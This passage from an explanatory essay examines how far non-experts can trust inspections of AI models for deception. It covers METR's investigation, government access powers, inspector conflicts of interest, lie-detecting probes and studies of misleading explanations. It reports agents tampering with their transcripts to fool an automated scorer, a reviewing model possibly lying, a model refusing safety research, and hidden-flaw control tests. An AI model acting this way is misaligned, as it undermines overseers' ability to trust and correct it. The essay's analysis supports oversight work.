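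It is therefore broadly correct that the investigation relied on transcripts and could not query the main model. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of these words in either. As far as the two reports show, nobody read the model's internal states. OpenAI could perhaps still do so by running the transcripts through the model again, because the model has been encrypted but not deleted. The result would be incomplete, however, because most of the transcripts are missing small pieces.

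Readings might have been particularly useful here because the agents had tried to tamper with the written record. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and some found ways to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and couldn't rule out more successful attempts.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. METR says the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing and might even have lied in its analysis, although the investigators saw no specific case of lying.

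### Governments that ask and governments that can demand

In Britain, government testers depend on the developers' cooperation. The AI Security Institute has thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as a coding assistant. They found no confirmed sabotage, though the model often refused to take part in the research.

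Such access can also end without notice. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. This had not happened with an Anthropic model before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that a month earlier the AI minister had defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation.

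The European Union has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*). A developer that refuses can face a fine. The Commission could begin to use these powers on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

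The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets more detailed rules. The Commission may demand access to the weights and the computers that host the model, the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the inspectors do, which would make it harder for the developer to learn which tests they use.

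The article on access doesn't mention activations by name, but it almost certainly covers them. They are part of a model's state while it runs, and anyone with the weights and the text can recompute them. The right to modify that state would presumably allow steering too. The separate, voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), from 2025, lists activations among the things developers should give evaluators "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues think that full access to a model's internals corresponds only to the most demanding of the Code's three standards for "appropriate".

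The Commission can evaluate a model only to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, when the information it already has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. Its access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Code counts manipulation of large populations as a systemic risk, so a model that misled millions of patients might well qualify. But the law doesn't let a patient who doubts one answer order an inspection.

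### The inspector's own interests

A developer has the fullest view of its model and usually the most to lose from an unfavourable reading. Anthropic, for example, both sells Claude and reports what it finds inside it. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat a reading of Claude without the company's help, whereas a rival laboratory that doubts a drug company's trial can buy the drug and run its own. The developer also decides which transcripts to examine, which tools to use and when to stop looking. Its staff may make these decisions honestly and still favour the company, much as the forensic psychologists gave scores that favoured whichever side had hired them.

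Anthropic has published readings that make its models look bad, including signs that they suspected they were being tested without saying so and one that described a model's clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. This is good evidence that the company doesn't suppress every embarrassing result, but it doesn't show how many other bad readings the company found or whether it left out worse ones. Publishing these readings also benefits Anthropic, since they show that its tools can find problems and support its reputation for candour. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has a clearer interest in readings that find something.

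Outside inspectors have their own reasons to be careful about what they publish. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that it depends on good relations with developers. It worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

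The EU's rules are meant to limit this dependence. Before the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must declare any interests. But the organisations with the most experience of this work are likely to have such contracts. Apollo, for example, says it has worked with all the leading AI companies on pre-release testing.

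Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a developer's own staff, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. An evaluator with that access could run the developer's probe on transcripts the developer had not selected. If the probe reportedly detected nothing, the evaluator could also check whether it had been used with the right layer and a sensible threshold.

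## How far can a non-expert rely on an inspection?

Suppose an independent evaluator gets full access to a medical chatbot, runs a probe on its answers and finds no sign of deception. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together sees this result next to the chatbot's reply. The patient wanted to know whether the chatbot was sincere because they couldn't judge the reply themselves, but they can't judge the inspection either. Deciding whether a score from one layer of a network indicates honesty takes at least as much expertise as deciding whether two drugs interact.

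The patient therefore has to trust that the evaluator ran the probe properly and reported the result honestly, and that the probe responds to lying rather than to something that often accompanies it. If somebody vouches for the evaluator, the patient has to decide whether to trust that person, and so on. Goldman finds this problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

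When a reading is given in words, a non-expert also has to rely on the second model that wrote the description, which sometimes invents details. The New York Times' *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem* considers asking a language model how a medical model reached a breast cancer diagnosis, and concludes that "you can't trust an A.I. to translate the motives of another A.I." while all of them are under suspicion.

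That conclusion is too strong, because courts and employers often rely on doubtful witnesses after checking them. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that philosophers can model AI systems as human testifiers, even if the systems lack the intentions that testimony normally requires. If the patient treats the second model as one more witness, Goldman's questions about interests, agreement and past performance apply to it too. One answer is worrying because the second model is often a modified copy of the suspect one.

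### Testing the inspectors

The regress matters less if inspectors are easier to check than the answers they inspect. Goldman's account of track records suggests how they could be easier to check. A novice can't work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice who knows no astronomy can conclude that the astronomer is an expert.

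Researchers can arrange the same kind of test for lie detection. An organisation could take 20 models, train ten of them to hide a secret, and have inspectors publish their verdicts before the organisation reveals which ten. A non-expert could read the scores without understanding activations. Goldman points out that experts often answer questions with countless possible answers, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. An inspector chooses between only two answers, but someone who tossed a coin for each model would still get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. Such a small test is much worse at measuring false alarms, because an inspector who wrongly flags 5% of honest models would still clear all ten honest models about 60% of the time.

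Unlike the astronomer, whose record consists of real eclipses, the inspector has a record based on lies that somebody planted. If the inspector misses a real lie by a chatbot, that lie might never come to light and so never count against the inspector. The inspector's record is therefore useful only to the extent that the planted lies resemble real ones.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that success on planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviour that was not planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus pick out odd behaviour and look for its cause by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After Claude Opus renamed two misleading labels in the code, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30.

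The researchers then gave another model the original transcripts and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also inspect the model that had behaved oddly, using a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle. All three tools had previously helped auditors find planted behaviour, but none improved these predictions. This held for predictors from three companies.

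Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour is unusually easy to spot. A model trained to hide a secret word may represent that word in its activations when it appears nowhere in the text, so the tool's output looks strange. The cause of an ordinary mistake, however, is usually already in the prompt. The tools' outputs mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases.

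This is a serious warning about track records built on planted behaviour, but it doesn't show that the tools would miss a real hidden aim. The experiment examined why models make odd mistakes, not whether they lie, and it didn't include lie-detecting probes. An aim that a model acquired in training might also be missing from the text, which would make it more like the planted secrets. This is hard to check because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, developers most need these tools for questions that no other method can answer.

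A second advantage is that several inspectors can examine the same model. As with experts, their agreement adds weight only if they are at least partly independent. A second inspector who reruns the first one's probe can expose a false report or a careless mistake, but not a fault in the probe, which will give the same wrong score both times. To test for a faulty probe, the second inspector has to build a different detector from different examples.

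Even then, the inspectors may share a motive to exaggerate. Goldman warns that a whole research community might overstate its evidence to outsiders because its funding depends on their good opinion. People who build tools for reading models could be tempted in the same way.

The last advantage is that one inspection of a popular model could serve millions of patients, whereas a patient can't pay for an investigation of one doctor's motives. It would therefore be worth spending a great deal to get the inspection right. But a mistake would also reach millions of people, and the result may not apply to every copy of the model. A business may have added its own system prompt, and the developer may release a new version a month later. A patient who sees a year-old certificate beside an answer can't tell whether it still applies to the model that gave the answer.

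### Shulman's argument for trustworthy AI advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for scenarios of a world with superhuman AI, makes a more ambitious case for this kind of checking. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagines an official asking ChatGPT how the government should regulate the company that made it. The official would have good reason to doubt the reply, but Shulman argues that a combination of tests could eventually let people with opposed interests trust the same kind of AI advice.

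The tests begin with questions whose answers the model can't have seen. Researchers can train a model on text written before a certain date and ask it what happened afterwards. This measures accuracy well on subjects with many separate cases, such as the careers of a million workers. It works less well for economics and politics, because there is only one history. Shulman points out that training a model to predict the 2008 recession also teaches it a lot about unemployment that year.

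A good score would show that the adviser knows a lot and tells the truth when someone will check. An adviser with a hidden aim could do equally well and slant only the answers that nobody can check. Shulman proposes looking inside the model for the concepts it uses to represent what is true, which it needs for making predictions, and taking the answer from there. This would solve the problem if it worked, but it is currently the weakest part of Shulman's argument because truth probes may track popular opinion instead of truth. The two are most likely to differ in political disputes.

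Agreement between political opponents would help a novice most, and recognizing it requires no technical knowledge. Shulman imagines computer scientists on the left and right each training their own model and applying the same interpretability methods. If they get the same answers, even someone who isn't paying much attention can see that they agree. Shulman compares this to scientists of every religion agreeing about when the dinosaurs lived.

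If two opposing teams each trained a model and read the same answer from its internal states, their agreement would be good evidence that neither had rigged its model, since models rigged by opponents would probably disagree. It would be much weaker evidence that the answer was true. Both teams would probably train their models on much of the same internet text and read them with the same methods, so a mistake in the text or the methods could appear in both results.

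Shulman also proposes training an AI to deceive while it follows strict rules of reasoning and reporting. If a strong model trained this way can't deceive people without breaking the rules, people have more reason to trust answers that follow them. Shulman mentions an early experiment in which researchers at Redwood Research had GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws and tested ways of keeping the flaws out. They made some progress but didn't stop every flaw. This kind of test is useful because the researchers know which model is trying to deceive them. However, rules that stop one model may not stop a more capable one, so researchers would have to repeat the test as models improved.

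Independent watchdogs could use cheap AI labour to check an enormous number of claims. But Shulman concedes that other people will build deceptive systems and say that theirs passed the same tests, so a bystander who can't check may remain "epistemically helpless" about which system to believe. He also admits that backdoors are hard to rule out, since governments can't reliably find every one even in ordinary software like Windows.

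*Project ideas* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion about who can check what. An organisation that can develop its own AI might repeat the key experiments or even a whole training run, but someone who doesn't know the basics would have to rely on track records and endorsements. Forethought thanks Shulman for many of the ideas, so its agreement isn't fully independent. *Project ideas* also suggests establishing trusted methods before anyone knows which side of a controversy they will favour, because people have a motive to reject a method once they know it gives an answer they dislike. Developers and their critics could similarly agree on a lie detector and its threshold before anyone runs it.

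Under Shulman's proposal, the patient would still be taking somebody's word, but it would be the word of several institutions with conflicting interests instead of one company. Most people come to trust vaccines in roughly this way. Many don't, however, and Shulman acknowledges that the public can't always tell when scientists agree.

### How much should a report change a novice's mind?

Even when an inspector is honest, the value of a report depends on how common lies are. Nobody knows how often chatbots are insincere, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's statements are insincere, or 100 in every 10,000. Suppose also that a probe catches 73% of these, which is the corrected result for the intent probe on role-playing scenarios, and raises false alarms on 1% of honest statements.

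The probe flags 73 of the 100 insincere statements and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so a flagged statement has a 73/172, or 42%, chance of being insincere. Most flags are false alarms, but a flag is still a good reason to get a second opinion. The probe passes the other 27 insincere statements and 9,801 honest ones, so a passed statement has a 27/9,828, or about 0.27%, chance of being insincere, down from 1% before the test.

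Now suppose the probe catches only 5% of insincere statements, with the same false alarm rate. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.52, the same as the intent probe's score on models trained to lie. A flag raises the probability of insincerity to about 4.8%, and a clean result lowers it only to 0.96%. A patient who read "no deception detected" would learn almost nothing, but would see the same wording as with the better probe.

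False alarms matter more as lies become rarer, because there are fewer lies to catch and more honest statements to flag by mistake. The table shows the better probe applied to 10,000 statements.

| Share of statements that are insincere | Insincere statements flagged | Honest statements flagged | Chance that a flagged statement is insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 730 | 90 | 89% |
| 1% | 73 | 99 | 42% |
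| 0.1% | 7 | 100 | 7% |

If 1% of statements are insincere, and a probe catches 73% of them with a 1% false alarm rate, about 42% of the statements it flags will be insincere. Catching every insincere statement would raise that share only to 50%, while reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 88%.

The patient also has to allow for a dishonest inspector. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the inspector reports "clean" whatever the better probe shows. About 42 of the 100 insincere statements would then get a clean report, instead of 27, and a clean report would lower the probability of insincerity only to about 0.42%. A flag would still mean a 42% probability, because a dishonest inspector never issues one. So if the patient's only worry is that the inspector favours the developer, a flag deserves more trust than a clean report.

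A second inspector who reran the same probe would help. If each inspector independently had a 20% chance of always reporting "clean", two clean reports would lower the probability to about 0.30%. Adding more inspectors with the same probe could not lower it below 0.27%, because they would all miss the same lies.

This calculation assumes that a dishonest inspector is no more likely when the chatbot is insincere. The assumption is generous, because a company that trained its model to mislead patients has more reason to want a friendly inspector. If the chance of a dishonest inspector were 60% for insincere statements and 20% for honest ones, a single clean report would lower the probability of insincerity only to about 0.72%. A non-expert who suspects the developer should be especially careful about an inspection the developer arranged.

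### How people respond to explanations

People shown an inspection result are unlikely to do these calculations. Researchers don't seem to have studied how patients or customers react to readings of a model's activations, but they have studied how people react when an AI explains its answers. The comparison is closest for readings in ordinary language, which look much like explanations.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates and gave them difficult science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam. Most couldn't have solved the problems, so they had to judge an AI's answer largely from what came with it. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Each group had 25 people.

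| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60% | 54% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| The answer and the model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| The answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this best for the argument in favour, which led people to accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. With the written reasoning, people accepted more correct answers and about the same number of wrong ones, a better result than the conclusion suggests. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone would produce a gap as large as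 the one between 54% and 47% about three times in ten.

In 83% of cases, people said that the argument in favour helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the written reasoning. But the arguments came from a different model, which had played no part in reaching the answer. A fluent description of a chatbot's motives could likewise satisfy readers while having little to do with how the chatbot works.

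*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar result, in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and didn't assess its content. The paper recommends making people answer a question, such as why the AI might be wrong, before they accept its advice.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) ran a larger study of explanations designed to mislead. They showed 205 people multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Each person saw 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. When people said they were relying on the explanation, as they did about 65% of the time, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. So people who could check an answer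 could often protect themselves, but novices usually don't know enough to check.

The results on biology, medicine and health are particularly worrying because people trusted the wrong answers more than the correct ones (5.10 versus 4.76). The most persuasive explanations had a neutral tone and cited sources or statistics, much like a professional inspection report.

The study also reports that people unfamiliar with AI trusted misleading explanations more than self-described experts did, by about 4.7 to 4.2, but Fan and colleagues say these groups are too small for reliable comparisons. The unfamiliar group was probably one person, since it supplied only 28 ratings of misleading explanations and each participant was shown 30. The experts' 141 ratings probably came from about five people. Across the three larger groups in between, trust in misleading explanations rose slightly with knowledge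 of AI, from 4.31 to 4.46. There is better evidence that education helps. People with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers almost 0.6 points less than correct ones, while the gap was 0.2 to 0.3 for people without a degree.

### What to ask about an inspection

A novice can ask useful questions about an inspection without understanding how the probe works, such as which lies the inspectors tested it on. A good report would include a result such as the probe catching 70 of 100 lies told by models trained to give slanted medical advice. If the inspectors tested it only on models told to lie about trivia, a patient has little reason to expect the same performance on medical advice. A report with no test results deserves almost no weight, however technical it sounds.

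The false alarm rate is just as important, and inspectors should report what kind of honest statements they used to measure it. A novice can also use this rate to check an inspector's work. In the example where 1% of statements are insincere, an inspector who ran the better probe on 1,000 statements would expect about 17 flags, roughly ten of them false alarms. A report of no flags would suggest that the probe wasn't working as described or that someone had left results out.

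A non-expert should also find out who ran the inspection, who paid for it and who could have stopped its publication. An unfavourable result from people with a stake in a tool is more convincing than a favourable one. The study that found no benefit from natural language autoencoders, for instance, had four authors, three of whom had helped to develop the tool, so its finding is hard to dismiss as a rival's attack.

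It also matters whether anyone else could repeat the inspection, and whether anyone has. For a closed model, whether others can repeat it depends on the developer. A patient can't repeat it, but can check whether a second organisation has done so with its own detector and had something to gain from proving the first one wrong. If only the developer could have run the inspection, the patient is still relying on the developer's word about the chatbot, as they would be without an inspection.
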